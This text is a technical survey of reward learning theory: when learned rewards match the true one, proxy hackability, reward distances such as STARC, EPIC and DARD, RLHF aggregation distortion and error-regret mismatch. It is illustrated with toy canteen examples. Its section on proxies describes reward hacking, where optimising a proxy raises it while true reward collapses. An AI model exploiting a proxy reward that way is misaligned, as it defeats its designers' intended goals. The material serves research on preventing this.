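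Rankings of longer sequences sometimes supply the missing information. At γ = 0.9, a customer with reward A is indifferent between ordering the second dish forever and ordering the third dish once and the first dish ever after, since both have a return of 9. That tie reveals the second dish's reward of 0.9. Delay replaces the lottery here, but this only works if the customer is patient. At γ = 0.1, compare the rewards (1, 0.7, 0) and (1, 0.3, 0). On the first day when two sequences of orders differ, the difference is worth at least 0.3, while everything after that day is worth at most about 0.11 in total. Both rewards therefore favor the sequence with the better dish on that day. They rank all endless sequences of orders the same way, but still disagree about whether the second dish is better than an even mix of the first and third.

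An error-free judge can supply cardinal information if the learner asks about lotteries directly. The learner offers a choice between the second dish for certain and a lottery that gives the first dish with probability p and the third otherwise, then adjusts p until the judge is indifferent. This happens at p = 0.9 under A and p = 0.1 under D. This method works only if people judge lotteries by their expected return. Skalse and Abate cite a long line of research showing that people are often sensitive to risk. A customer who dislikes gambling would need a higher p, and the learner would mistake this caution for a stronger liking for the second dish.

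### Proxies that never reverse an order

Agreement about every pair of policies may be more than anyone needs. Suppose an engineer optimises a proxy, meaning a reward that stands in for the true one. It might be harmless for the proxy to ignore some differences between policies, so long as it never ranks the worse of two policies higher. Skalse, Howe and colleagues (2022), in *Defining and Characterizing Reward Hacking*, made this idea precise. A pair of rewards is hackable, relative to a set of policies, if the set contains two policies π and π' with

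J₁(π) < J₁(π') and J₂(π) > J₂(π').

A pair of reward functions is unhackable if the two never rank any two policies in opposite orders, though one may tie policies that the other separates.

The definition covers every pair of policies, not only the optimal ones, because training moves through a series of policies and often stops before reaching the best one. In some published experiments, the true reward rose with the proxy at first, then suddenly collapsed as the proxy kept rising. Skalse, Howe and colleagues also cite Pan and colleagues, who built proxies by hand for several environments and found that optimising them led to reward hacking in five of nine settings.

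Unhackability isn't an equivalence relation. The zero reward Z gives every policy the same value, so it forms an unhackable pair with both A and D, even though A and D form a hackable pair. Any safety guarantee stated in terms of unhackability therefore has to exclude such trivial rewards.

Skalse, Howe and colleagues prove that if a pair of reward functions is unhackable over the set of all policies, including randomising ones, then either both rank all policies the same way or at least one is trivial. Once trivial rewards are excluded, unhackability is therefore as strict as requiring the same ranking.

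The reason is again linearity. If a canteen policy sometimes serves each dish, we can raise the probability of the second dish by 0.02 and lower each of the others by 0.01. This raises the daily value under A, where the change is 0.02 × 0.9 − 0.01 = +0.008, but lowers it under D, where the change is 0.02 × 0.1 − 0.01 = −0.008.

The same construction works in general. Each reward gives an arrow of length 1 that points where its value rises fastest as the visit counts change. If the arrows for R₁ and R₂ coincide, the rewards rank all policies the same way. If they differ, subtracting the R₂ arrow from the R₁ arrow gives a direction in which moving the counts raises J₁ and lowers J₂. A small enough step in this direction from a policy that takes every action with positive probability always gives visit counts that another policy can produce.

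Considering only policies that do well under the proxy doesn't help, because the step can be arbitrarily small. Suppose the true reward is A and the proxy is D. Serving the three dishes with probabilities 0.98, 0.01 and 0.01 is worth 0.981 a day under D, and changing to 0.975, 0.02 and 0.005 lowers this to 0.977. Both values are close to the maximum of 1. Under A, the same change raises the value from 0.989 to 0.993.

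When only finitely many policies are available, however, Skalse, Howe and colleagues show that there is always at least one unhackable pair in which neither reward is trivial. Suppose the canteen can only choose one dish and serve it all the time. If the second number in A rises from 0.9 to 1, the first two dishes tie, and any higher number would reverse their order. The reward at the tie, (1, 1, 0), ranks the three policies differently from A but doesn't reverse any pair.

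Their main example is a robot that decides which rooms of a house to clean and earns the sum of the rewards for those rooms:

| True reward (attic, bedroom, kitchen) | Proxy | Hackable? |
|---|---|---|
| 1, 1, 1 | 1, 1, 0 | no |
| 1, 1, 1 | 1, 0, 0 | yes: attic alone against bedroom and kitchen |
| 1, 1.5, 2 | 1, 1, 1 | no |
| 1, 1.5, 3 | 1, 1, 1 | yes: attic and bedroom against kitchen alone |

The proxy can safely leave out the kitchen, but not both the kitchen and the bedroom. Roughly, an omission is harmless if everything omitted matters no more in total than any single thing the proxy includes. A proxy that gives 1 for each room is safe when the rooms matter about equally, but it fails when the kitchen is worth more than the other two together. A designer who was just trying to keep the reward simple would not see either choice as a mistake.

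Even the safe proxies are safe only if the robot never randomises. In the top row, cleaning the kitchen every day and the attic on 40% of days is worth 1.4 under the true reward and 0.4 under the proxy. Cleaning only the attic every day is worth 1 under both, so the two rewards rank these policies in opposite orders.

Skalse, Howe and colleagues also define a stricter relation called simplification, in which the proxy can tie policies that the true reward ranks differently, but must also tie any policies that the true reward ties. The proxy in the third row is a simplification, but the one in the top row isn't, because it gives a higher reward for cleaning only the attic than for cleaning only the kitchen, while the true reward is the same for both.

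They conclude that learned rewards may be better as aids to training a policy than as specifications to optimise, but they concede that their conservative definition weakens this conclusion. One tiny reversal between two policies that nobody would use is enough to make a pair of rewards hackable. *Correlated Proxies* (2024) proposes a more forgiving test, which *Repairing Reward Functions with Feedback to Mitigate Reward Hacking* (2025) also adopts. The proxy must correlate with the true reward under some base policy, such as typical human driving, and it is hackable only if optimising it leads to a lower true reward than the base policy gets. If a canteen's base policy is to serve each dish a third of the time, A and D have a correlation of about 0.65. Maximising D leads the canteen to serve only the first dish, which is worth 1 under A, compared with 0.63 for the base policy. D therefore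 passes this test, although it reverses the order of infinitely many pairs of policies.

For most purposes, the size of a reversal matters more than its existence, and one can measure it with distances that are zero exactly when two rewards rank all policies the same way. The theorem on unhackable pairs shows that, when policies can randomise, any criterion that rules out both reversals and trivial rewards must require the full ranking.

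### A record of behaviour passes

One might expect a criterion this strict to require a real understanding of what someone values. For a maximum-causal-entropy demonstrator it doesn't. Recall that for such a person, the expected reward of an action equals α log π(a | s) + V(s) − γ E[V(S')], where V is the soft value function. Rearranging this gives

α log π(a | s) = E[ R(s, a, S') + γ V(S') − V(s) ]

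The expression in the brackets is the true reward after potential shaping, with V as the potential. Taking the expectation over the next state is a redistribution, and dividing by α is a scaling. The logarithm of the observed policy therefore ranks all policies exactly as the true reward does.

The first version of the two-door example illustrates this. The best action behind either door earns 1, and again γ = 0.9 and α = 1.

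| Action | True reward | Logarithm of its probability |
|---|---|---|
| Left door | 0 | −0.88 |
| Right door | 0 | −0.54 |
| Better action behind the left door | 1 | −0.31 |
| Worse action behind the left door | 0 | −1.31 |
| Either action behind the right door | 1 | −0.69 |

The last column ranks every plan correctly, even though, taken at face value, it describes someone who dislikes everything, and the left door more than the right one. Going left and then choosing the better action is worth −0.88 + 0.9 × (−0.31) = −1.16, and going right is worth −0.54 + 0.9 × (−0.69) = −1.16. These two plans also tie under the true reward, at 0.9. In both columns, going left and then choosing the worse action is worth 0.9 less than either.

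A learner can compute these logarithms by counting how often the person takes each action in each state, without needing the transition function or discount factor or solving a planning problem. *Fast Rates for Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Schlaginhaufen and Kamgarpour, 2026) proves a closely related result for tasks of fixed length. Suppose a standard maximum-entropy inverse reinforcement learning algorithm can choose any reward of the form β log p, where p is a policy from some class and β is the weight on the entropy bonus. Running it is then equivalent to imitating the demonstrator by picking the policy in that class that makes the recorded actions most probable. This holds for both finite samples and unlimited data.

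For a Boltzmann-rational demonstrator, the plain logarithm can fail. Such a person picks each door half the time, so the logarithms for the doors are equal. But the logarithms for the best actions behind them are −0.31 on the left and −0.69 on the right, so the left door ranks higher when the two should tie. Subtracting the logarithm of the most probable action's probability in each state fixes this. The result is −βL(s, a), a shaped and scaled version of the true reward. A record of behaviour meets this criterion too, but the learner must know which of the two models is correct to process it properly.

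ORD still rules out rewards B, D and Z when the truth is A, and a learner that meets it can tell which of any two policies would be better for the person in the training environment. An agent that maximises the logarithms without the entropy bonus can also outperform the noisy person who produced them. But a theorem that an algorithm recovers the reward "up to policy ordering" is no evidence that the algorithm has separated what a person wants from what the person does, since a table of action frequencies meets the same standard. The two columns of rewards start to rank policies differently only when the environment changes.

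### Adding rewards across people

The ranking also omits the unit of the reward, which matters when a decision affects more than one person. Suppose a canteen must choose one of three dishes to serve two customers, and wants to maximise the sum of their rewards. The first customer's rewards for the three dishes are (1, 0.9, 0) and the second customer's are (0, 0.2, 1). The sums are (1, 1.1, 1), so the canteen should serve the second dish.

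Multiplying a customer's reward by ten changes nothing about how that customer ranks policies, but it changes the sum:

| Rewards | Sum | Best dish |
|---|---|---|
| (1, 0.9, 0) and (0, 0.2, 1) | (1, 1.1, 1) | 2 |
| (10, 9, 0) and (0, 0.2, 1) | (10, 9.2, 1) | 1 |
| (1, 0.9, 0) and (0, 2, 10) | (1, 2.9, 10) | 3 |

Any of the three dishes can be best, depending on how the two customers' rewards are scaled. The second dish is best only when the weight on (1, 0.9, 0), relative to the other customer's reward, lies between 0.89 and 2. A learner could therefore meet the same-ordering criterion for each customer and still be unable to tell which dish to serve them both. The problem comes entirely from scaling. Shaping doesn't contribute, because the sum of two shaped rewards is a shaped version of the sum.

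Each way of choosing a common unit relies on an assumption. Stretching every customer's reward to run from 0 to 1 treats a customer who barely cares about lunch as having as much at stake as one who will go hungry. We can also assume that everyone has the same β and infer the unit from how consistently they choose, but if customers in fact differ in how carefully they choose, this gives the careful ones more weight. Van der Laan and colleagues set the noise parameter to 1, which is a harmless choice of unit for one person but affects whose preferences count for more when rewards are added across people.

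Even a known common scale doesn't solve the problem if the data mix many people together. Gölz, Haghtalab and Yang (2025), in *Distortion of AI Alignment*, study this for language models, which companies usually train by fitting a single reward to comparisons from many people. They assume that everyone has utilities between 0 and 1 and answers with Boltzmann noise and the same β. If one person answered every question many times, the fitted reward would recover that person's utilities up to a constant. When a whole population answers, the fitted reward instead describes what they call a "mythical user", who may not resemble anyone.

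For example, suppose a canteen has a long menu and β = 5. About 32% of customers value one special dish at 1 and everything else at 0. The other 68% value the special dish at 0 and every other dish at 0.2. When customers compare the special dish with an ordinary one, the first group chooses it 99.3% of the time and the second group chooses it 26.9% of the time, so overall it wins half its comparisons. Ordinary dishes also win half their comparisons with each other, because everyone is indifferent between them. If each customer answers only one question, the answers don't reveal which dish is special, even though its average utility is 0.32, compared with 0.14 for any other.

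An individual's probability of choosing a dish doesn't rise in proportion to how much they prefer it. Increasing the strength of preference from 0 to 0.2 raises the probability by 23 percentage points, while increasing it from 0 to 1 raises the probability by only 49. Averaging the answers therefore gives mild preferences too much weight and strong ones too little.

Gölz and colleagues measure the damage by distortion, a concept from the theory of voting. It is the best achievable average utility divided by the average utility that a method achieves, in the worst case over populations. In the canteen the ratio is about 2.3. It approaches 2.5 as the majority's preference gets weaker and the share of devotees shrinks to keep every comparison even. This matches their general lower bound. When each person answers one question, every method has a distortion of at least

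(β/2) × (1 + exp(−β)) / (1 − exp(−β))

which is 2.53 for β = 5. The noise is a help even so. If people answered without error, their rankings would carry no sign of how strongly they felt, and the distortion would have to grow with the number of options, at least in proportion to its square root.

Some methods do much worse than the bound. The standard approach, reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), fits one reward and then trains the model to maximise it. Its distortion is at least about β when there is no limit on how far the trained model may move from the original one. In practice, developers set such a limit, and the distortion can then grow exponentially with β. It can even be unbounded for a given β, depending on how the developers select the pairs that people compare. Direct preference optimisation, a popular method that skips the separate reward model, is equivalent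 to RLHF in this analysis.

Nash learning from human feedback does better. It is designed to find a policy whose outputs are preferred at least half the time over those of any other permitted policy, and its distortion stays at about β/2 with or without the limit. For large β, this is the best possible guarantee when each person answers one question.

Asking each customer several questions could reveal how strongly some of them prefer the special dish, since they choose it almost every time. But the lower bound of Gölz and colleagues still applies to any method that avoids options that lose every head-to-head comparison. Voting theorists generally consider avoiding such options desirable, and both RLHF and Nash learning do so. If slightly fewer customers love the special dish, it narrowly loses to everything else on the menu, and these methods reject it no matter how many questions each customer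 answers.

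## Being approximately right

A learner with finite data almost never gets a reward exactly right, even up to equivalence. Suppose a customer's true reward is A = (1, 0.9, 0). One canteen learns (1, 0.89, 0) and another learns −A = (−1, −0.9, 0). Both fail the same-ordering criterion, since each learned reward puts some pair of menus (policies that mix the dishes) in the wrong order. But the first canteen never loses more than 0.01 a day by using its learned reward to choose between two menus, while the second will always serve the worst dish. A yes-or-no criterion can't distinguish these errors, so we need a distance between rewards.

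The obvious candidate is the Euclidean or L₂ distance, which is the square root of the summed squared differences. Skalse and Abate show that it misleads in both directions:

| Pair of rewards | L₂ distance | Rankings of all menus |
|---|---|---|
| A and C = (10, 9, 0) | 12.1 | identical |
| A and B = (1, 0, 0.9) | 1.27 | different |
| 0.01 × A and −0.01 × A | 0.027 | opposite |

They criticise earlier work by Hong and colleagues, which measured how much a wrong behavioural model can distort the learned reward, for using L₂ distance to measure the error. A learned reward with a small error in L₂ distance can still reverse every preference.

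### Tying distance to regret

A useful distance should reflect what goes wrong when someone relies on the learned reward R₂ in place of the true reward R₁. Suppose an agent switches from policy π₁ to policy π₂ because π₂ scores at least as well under R₂. Its regret is J₁(π₁) − J₁(π₂), the true value that the switch costs. Skalse, Motwani and colleagues (2023), in *STARC*, compare this loss with the range of R₁, which is the gap in true value between the best policy and the worst. They call a distance d sound if there is a constant U such that, for all rewards and all policies with J₂(π₂) ≥ J₂(π₁),

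J₁(π₁) − J₁(π₂) ≤ U · (max J₁ − min J₁) · d(R₁, R₂).

Under a sound distance, nearby rewards can't lead to a large loss. But a distance could be sound and still useless, for instance by putting every pair of different rewards at distance 1. They therefore also ask for completeness. A distance is complete if there is a positive constant L such that, for every R₁ and R₂, some pair of policies with J₂(π₂) ≥ J₂(π₁) has

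J₁(π₁) − J₁(π₂) ≥ L · (max J₁ − min J₁) · d(R₁, R₂).

Completeness also requires two rewards to be at distance 0 if each gives all policies the same value. If d is sound and complete, two rewards are at distance 0 exactly when they rank policies in the same order, so d is a graded version of ORD. L₂ distance is neither sound nor complete, as the table shows.

The distance d is a pseudometric. It is never negative, it is symmetric, and it satisfies the triangle inequality, but two different rewards can be at distance 0.

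### Building the distance

STARC, which stands for Standardised Reward Comparison, removes the three changes that preserve the ranking of all policies (shaping, redistribution and scaling) and then measures what is left:

1. Replace each reward with a standard representative of all the rewards that differ from it by shaping and redistribution. Skalse and Abate use the representative with the smallest L₂ size.
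2. Divide the result by its size, so that scaling no longer matters. A reward that has become zero stays at zero.
3. Take half the L₂ distance between the two results. The answer lies between 0 and 1.

In the canteen example, the first step just subtracts the mean. For A the mean is 0.633, which leaves (0.367, 0.267, −0.633). Dividing this by its size, 0.779, gives (0.471, 0.342, −0.813). C ends up at the same point, so its distance from A is 0. B becomes (0.471, −0.813, 0.342), which differs from A's result by 1.155 in each of the last two entries. The L₂ distance between them is 1.63, and half of that is 0.82.

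| Learned reward | Distance from A | Largest possible regret, as a share of the range of A |
|---|---|---|
| C = (10, 9, 0) | 0 | 0 |
| (1, 0.89, 0) | 0.005 | 0.01 |
| (1, 0.8, 0) | 0.05 | 0.1 |
| D = (1, 0.1, 0) | 0.42 | 0.8 |
| Z = (0, 0, 0) | 0.5 | 1 |
| B = (1, 0, 0.9) | 0.82 | 0.99 |
| −A = (−1, −0.9, 0) | 1 | 1 |

The two columns generally rise together, but Z is an exception. It is closer to A than B is, yet it permits slightly more regret because it gives a canteen no reason to avoid switching from the best dish to the worst.

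Finding the smallest representative is impractical in a large environment. Skalse, Motwani and colleagues offer an alternative that they call value-adjusted levelling. Pick any fixed policy π, let V be the expected return from each state when following π, and replace R(s, a, s') with

E[ R(s, a, S') + γ V(S') − V(s) ].

Taking the expectation removes redistribution, and using V as a potential removes shaping. If π chooses among the dishes at random, this again subtracts the mean. The learner must be able to sample from the transition function but doesn't need to know it, and estimating V for a fixed policy is routine in reinforcement learning.

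### Why it works, and what the constants hide

We can prove soundness for the canteen in a few lines. Let u₁ and u₂ be the standardised rewards, and let δ be the list of differences in each dish's probability between menus π₁ and π₂.

1. The learned reward scores π₂ at least as high as π₁, so u₂ · δ ≤ 0.
2. Hence u₁ · δ ≤ (u₁ − u₂) · δ, which is at most the length of u₁ − u₂ times the length of δ.
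3. The length of u₁ − u₂ is 2d by construction. The length of δ is at most √2, which it reaches when each menu consists of one dish.
4. To turn u₁ · δ back into a loss, multiply by the size of R₁ after subtracting the mean. With three dishes, this size is at most 0.816 of the range.

The regret, as a share of the range, is therefore at most 2.31 × d. A similar calculation, with δ pointing along u₁ − u₂, shows that some pair of menus has a regret of at least 0.87 × d. Skalse, Motwani and colleagues prove that such constants exist in every environment with finitely many states and actions, for every distance built on this plan. These distances can differ in the representatives and measures of size they use.

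The choice of distance matters less than one might expect, because all sound and complete distances agree up to constant factors. If d and d' are both sound and complete, the largest regret as a share of the range is at least L × d and at most U' × d', so d can't exceed (U'/L) × d'. The same argument bounds d' by a constant multiple of d. Skalse, Motwani and colleagues conclude that they have "essentially a complete answer" to the question of how to compare rewards.

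That conclusion is right about which pairs of rewards are at distance 0 and about what happens in the limit, but the constants can be very large. Consider a canteen with two dishes, where one day in a thousand is a feast day. The customer always prefers the first dish, by 1 on ordinary days and by 100 on feast days. The learned reward is correct for feast days but reverses the preference on ordinary days. The feast-day entries dominate the size of both rewards, so the standard STARC distance is only 0.01. Yet a canteen that maximises the learned reward serves the wrong dish on 999 days in a thousand and loses 91% of the range between the best and worst possible returns. If we instead weight each entry by how often that kind of day occurs, the distance is 0.30. Both distances are sound and complete, but a distance of 0.01 means very different things under each. A guarantee stated as a small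 distance is therefore informative only if it comes with the constant U for the environment.

Skalse and Abate also concede that their notion of regret is "quite strong". It covers every pair of policies, including pairs that no one would consider. For example, D is at distance 0.42 from A, but a canteen that maximises D loses nothing. They suggest that a weaker notion of regret might allow more permissive distances.

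Some papers already use weaker measures. *Learning the Preferences of a Learning Agent* (2026) arranges several from weak to strong. The weakest is the best-response distance, which is the total true reward lost by taking the action that each successive estimate favours. This distance is zero for both B and D when the true reward is A. A stronger measure is the divergence between the Boltzmann-rational policies that the estimated and true rewards produce, and the strongest measures compare the reward values directly. Lazzati and Metelli would choose the measure to suit the application, so a reward meant for planning in a particular environment counts as good if planning with it there goes well. Like the same-optimum criterion, a weak measure gives no guarantee for an agent that stops short of the optimum.

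### EPIC and DARD

*Quantifying Differences in Reward Functions* (Gleave, Dennis and colleagues, 2020) introduced the first distance of this kind. At the time, researchers usually tested a learned reward by training a policy on it and scoring that policy under the true reward. This takes a lot of compute, and a bad score may result from poor training rather than a wrong reward. A good score can also mislead, because a policy trained on a reward like B chooses the right dish until that dish runs out.

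Their distance, Equivalent-Policy Invariant Comparison or EPIC, first removes potential shaping by replacing R(s, a, s') with

R(s, a, s') + E[ γ R(s', A, S') − R(s, A, S') − γ R(S, A, S') ].

Here S, S' and A are independent random states and actions. Raising the potential of s lowers the first term and raises the third by the same amount, and the potential of s' cancels in a similar way. EPIC then computes the correlation ρ between the two adjusted rewards over a chosen distribution of transitions, called the coverage distribution, and returns the distance √((1 − ρ)/2). In the canteen, with all dishes weighted equally, EPIC is identical to STARC. The 0.65 correlation between A and D gives a distance of 0.42.

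The two come apart when there are several states. EPIC never uses the transition function, and the random S' may be a state that no action can reach from s. Gleave and colleagues did this deliberately, because a transition that is impossible in training may become possible later. It allows them to bound regret in environments the learner has never seen. If R₁ is the true reward and the agent follows the best policy for R₂, the regret is at most

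16 K ‖R₁‖₂ d / (1 − γ)

where d is the EPIC distance, ‖R₁‖₂ is the size of the true reward, and K measures how well the coverage distribution matches the transitions that the two optimal policies make. K must be large enough that K times the coverage probability of any transition is at least the probability that either policy makes that transition at any given time. With uniform coverage of n states and k actions, K can be as large as n²k.

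This bound is loose even in the canteen example. With γ = 0.9 and uniform coverage, K is 3 and the right-hand side is more than 370 times the distance. Regret can never exceed 10, so the bound is informative only when the distance is below about 0.03. The soundness argument above gives a bound of 23 times the distance.

Skalse, Motwani and colleagues also object that the bound measures the loss relative to the size of the reward, when it should be relative to the range of values that policies can achieve. Suppose two rewards give the same very large numbers to impossible transitions but opposite numbers to all possible ones. If the coverage distribution includes the impossible transitions, the correlation is close to 1 and the EPIC distance is close to 0, but an agent that optimizes the wrong reward gets the worst possible result. EPIC is therefore not sound in their sense. It isn't complete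 either, because it doesn't remove redistribution and so can assign a positive distance to rewards that rank all policies the same way.

Gleave and colleagues had already pointed out that no distance can bound regret from below in every environment. Suppose an environment moves to a random state whatever the agent does, and rewards depend only on the states. Every policy then does equally well, so an error in the reward causes no regret. A distance can therefore be complete only relative to a particular environment, and EPIC cannot be complete because it is meant to be usable in all of them.

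Wulfe, Ellis and colleagues (2022), in *Dynamics-Aware Comparison of Learned Reward Functions*, raised the practical objection that EPIC's averages include impossible transitions, such as a home robot teleporting across a room. A neural network trained to predict rewards has never seen such transitions, so its outputs for them are arbitrary. Their proposed alternative, the Dynamics-Aware Reward Distance (DARD), uses the same formula but draws the next states from a model of the environment, so nearly all the transitions it evaluates are realistic. In simulated navigation and robot-arm tasks, DARD reflected the similarity of learned rewards better than EPIC did.

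One term of DARD still pairs states that may not follow each other. Skalse, Motwani and colleagues use this in a counterexample where the agent cycles through three states in a fixed order, whatever it does. Two rewards are 0 on every possible transition and differ only on impossible ones. Every policy has value 0 under both rewards, yet the DARD distance between them is positive. Wulfe and colleagues also gave no bound on regret, so it is unclear whether a small DARD distance guarantees anything.

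To compare the distances in practice, Skalse, Motwani and colleagues generated random environments with 32 states and 4 actions and computed 223 different measures for 49,152 pairs of rewards. They then checked how well each measure tracked regret:

| Measure | Correlation with regret |
|---|---|
| EPIC | 0.778 |
| DARD | 0.782 |
| STARC with value-adjusted levelling, L₂ sizes and distances | 0.856 |
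| The same with L₁ (sums of absolute values) | 0.873 |
| EPIC's adjustment with largest-entry sizes and distances | 0.052 |

STARC did best, but results varied enough within each family to show that supposedly minor choices matter. The last row uses the same adjustment as the first. The experiment was also narrower than the theorems, because it measured only the regret of optimal policies.

A further experiment, on a simulated arm that reaches for a target, showed how hard these distances are to estimate by sampling. This version of STARC runs from 0 to 2. The estimate was 0.90 for a shaped copy of the true reward, which should be at distance 0, and 1.71 for the negated reward, which should be at 2. It was 1.26 for a reward with a second, less important target and 1.38 for a random reward. The order is sensible, so such estimates could be used to rank several learned rewards, but not in a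 regret bound, because an estimate of 0.9 is compatible with perfect agreement. Skalse, Motwani and colleagues suspect the error arises because the estimate adds up absolute values, which makes all the noise positive.

*Reward Distance Comparisons Under Transition Sparsity* (2025) proposes a successor, SRRD, for data that cover only a small part of the possible transitions. Like EPIC, SRRD has a bound on the regret, measured under one reward, of following the best policy for the other.

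Computing any of these distances requires the true reward, which is seldom available outside benchmarks. Gleave and colleagues suggest two partial substitutes. The first is to measure distance from a proxy reward built from a large data set. If the proxy is within ε of the true reward, then by the triangle inequality a learned reward's distance from the true reward is at most its distance from the proxy plus ε. The second is to compare rewards learned by different methods and put more trust in those that are close to each other. This closeness is weak evidence, though, if all the methods share the same false assumption about people.

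### Small changes in the observed behaviour

A distance lets us ask whether small errors in the data lead to small errors in the reward. Errors in the data are unavoidable because a learner estimates a policy from a finite number of choices. Skalse and Abate call a behavioural model ε-robust to δ-perturbation if every reward that exactly fits the observed policy is within ε of the true reward whenever that policy is within δ of the one the model predicts from the true reward. The definition covers only observed policies that at least one reward fits exactly.

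They prove that a model has this property exactly when any two rewards more than ε apart produce policies more than δ apart. If two distant rewards had nearby policies, a small disturbance could turn one policy into the other, and the learner would return the wrong reward.

No continuous behavioural model passes this test. Skalse and Abate prove that if a model turns small changes in the reward's numbers into small changes in the policy, it isn't ε-robust to δ-perturbation for any ε below 1 and any δ above 0, measured by the standard STARC distance. Both noisy models are continuous. The proof looks at rewards close to zero. A Boltzmann-rational customer with β = 1 orders as follows:

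| Reward | Dish 1 | Dish 2 | Dish 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.01 × A | 33.46% | 33.42% | 33.12% |
| −0.01 × A | 33.21% | 33.24% | 33.54% |

Each probability differs by less than half a percentage point between the two customers, but their rewards are exact opposites, at distance 1. A learner would need to watch roughly 190,000 orders to reduce its chance of misidentifying the customer to 2.5%.

The theorem doesn't cover the optimal demonstrator, whose behaviour can change abruptly when a reward changes slightly. An optimal customer behaves the same under A and B, which are 0.82 apart, so that model fails even without any disturbance.

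The inferred reward is much more accurate when the customer has clear preferences. Under A itself, the frequencies are 0.440, 0.398 and 0.162. If the learner rounds these to 0.44, 0.40 and 0.16, it infers a reward only 0.003 away from A. The theorem shows that no single δ works for all rewards, but the inferred reward can still be close to the true one in most cases.

One might therefore exclude rewards close to zero. Skalse and Abate think such rewards are unlikely, both as a description of a real person and as the output of a learning algorithm. But they also prove that the simplest way of excluding them, requiring every reward to have some minimum L₂ norm, doesn't work. For example, adding 10 to every entry of 0.01 × A and of its negative gives (10.01, 10.009, 10) and (9.99, 9.991, 10). Both are large, and both lead to the same orders as before, since adding a constant is a form of shaping.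 The general proof uses other potentials in the same way.

The minimum has to apply after we remove shaping and redistribution, which in the canteen means after subtracting the mean. This rules out the problem near zero, but very large rewards cause another. With β = 1, customers with rewards 100 × A = (100, 90, 0) and 100 × B = (100, 0, 90) both order the first dish on all but about one day in 22,000. Their policies are almost identical, but their rewards are still 0.82 apart.

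If we also set a maximum size, a guarantee is possible for Boltzmann-rational demonstrators. For every ε, some δ works, because a continuous one-to-one rule can't bring distant rewards arbitrarily close together on a bounded range that stays away from zero. How small δ has to be depends on the limits. Skalse and Abate warn that such restrictions help only if the true reward satisfies them and the algorithm is certain to return a reward that does too.

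Part of the trouble near zero is that STARC divides the loss by the range, so losing the full range counts the same whether that range is 0.01 or 100. A canteen that mistakes 0.01 × A for its opposite loses at most 0.01 a day. If the learner knows β, it can tell from the data that this customer barely cares, and a measure that kept the unit would rate the mistake as small. The divergence between the Boltzmann-rational policies for the two rewards, for example, is only about 0.00004. But keeping the unit makes sense only when β is known, because otherwise the learner can't tell from the orders how much the customer cares.

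### Low training error, high regret

Developers usually judge a learned reward by its error on data similar to its training data. This error is easy to measure, but it can be close to zero even when the reward leads to the worst possible policy.

Suppose a canteen learns a reward for each of three dishes from customers' ratings, and the true rewards are those of A. One meal in a thousand is the third dish, and the rest are split equally between the first and second. The canteen learns the rewards (1, 0.9, 1.1). Its average error is only 0.0011, and testing on fresh ratings of the same mix of meals would give the same figure. But the third dish now has the highest learned reward, so the canteen always serves it and loses 1 unit of true reward a day, the whole range of A. The STARC distance between the learned and true rewards does reflect this error, at 0.95.

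Fluri and colleagues study this gap, which they call error-regret mismatch, in *The Perils of Optimizing Learned Reward Functions* (2024). They prove that a sufficiently low expected error guarantees low regret, but that for any fixed level of error there are realistic data distributions under which regret can still be high. The canteen illustrates both results. If the rarest dish makes up a fraction q of the data and the average absolute error is ε, then the errors on any two dishes add up to at most ε/q. A canteen that serves the dish with the highest learned reward therefore loses at most ε/q a day. For any fixed q above zero, we can make this bound as small as we like by reducing ε. But with q = 0.001, the bound guarantees a loss below 0.1 only if the average error is below 0.0001, and for any fixed ε above zero, a rare enough dish makes the bound too large to be useful.

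How informative a guarantee that low error ensures low regret is depends on whether the data distribution or the error threshold is chosen first. If the distribution is chosen first and covers everything the agent could do, some threshold ε ensures a regret below 0.1. This is a strong guarantee, but the necessary ε may be far below anything achievable. A threshold chosen first, such as 0.001, does not ensure low regret without a condition on the data.

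This happens because the error is averaged over the behaviour that produced the data, whereas the regret depends on the behaviour that results from optimising the learned reward. An optimiser searches for the actions with the highest learned reward, including those whose reward the learner has overestimated.

A common precaution is to penalise the new policy for moving away from the one that generated the data. If the usual penalty has weight λ and the learned reward is R, the best policy multiplies each action's original probability by exp(R/λ), then rescales so the probabilities sum to 1. *How Neural Reward Models Learn Features for Policy Optimization* (2026) points out that judging a reward by the resulting policy amounts to weighting prediction errors exponentially, so the standard regression error is the wrong measure.

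Fluri and colleagues find that penalties of this kind don't remove the problem. Suppose the canteen learns (1, 0.9, 2), with an average error of 0.002. With λ = 0.1, the third dish rises from 0.1% of meals to 97%. With λ = 1, it rises only to 0.3%, but the first dish also rises only from 50% to 52%. The stronger penalty limits the harm from the error because it keeps the canteen from acting on much of what it has learned.

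Another approach is to keep correcting the reward as the policy changes. *Off-Policy Corrected Reward Modeling for Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2025) studies language models, where developers fit the reward to answers from an early version of the model and then use it to train later versions. The fitted reward becomes less accurate on the model's answers as the model moves away from that early version, and in this setting the estimate stays wrong for the new policy even with unlimited data from the old one. The remedy is to refit the reward during training, weighting each old example by its probability under the current policy divided by its probability under the original one. In the canteen with λ = 0.1, each rating of the third dish would count about 970 times as much as before, and the error on that dish would dominate the fit. Refitting once every several policy updates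 was enough to clearly beat the baseline methods on summarisation and chatbot tasks.

The correction requires the probability that the original policy assigned to each training example. It also can't supply information missing from the data. If no customer had ever tried the third dish, there would be no ratings of it to reweight, and the training error would be the same whatever the canteen's estimate of that dish.

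## Staying correct when the environment changes

The same-optimum and same-ordering criteria, and the STARC distance built on them, refer to a single environment. But people often learn a reward in one environment to use it in another. A robotics team records demonstrations in a laboratory and then sells the robot to households, and an economist studies choices made under last year's taxes to predict next year's. A transfer criterion for such cases treats two rewards as equivalent if they have the same optimal policies under a second transition function τ₂ or a second discount factor γ₂. A stricter version requires them to rank all policies in the same order there. Either version can cover a set of environments, and it gets stricter as the set grows.

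Skalse and Abate prove that, except in degenerate cases, data from a standard demonstrator in one environment cannot meet the transfer criterion for another, even if the two environments differ only slightly. A small example contains most of the proof and suggests which extra assumptions would help.

### A small change in the odds

Suppose the canteen offers a sandwich worth 0.5 and a surprise dish that is equally likely to be curry or stew. Curry is worth 1 + M to the customer and stew is worth 1 − M, for some number M. The surprise dish is worth 1 on average, whatever M is. Customers with M = 0, M = 100 and M = −100 differ only by S'-redistribution, so they order the surprise dish equally often.

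Now the kitchen starts serving curry slightly more often, with probability 0.5 + d. The surprise dish is worth

(0.5 + d)(1 + M) + (0.5 − d)(1 − M) = 1 + 2dM

With d = 0.01 and M = −100, its value falls from 1 to −1, and the customer should switch to the sandwich. A customer with M = 0 should keep ordering as before. A learner trained only on orders under the old odds can't distinguish these two customers.

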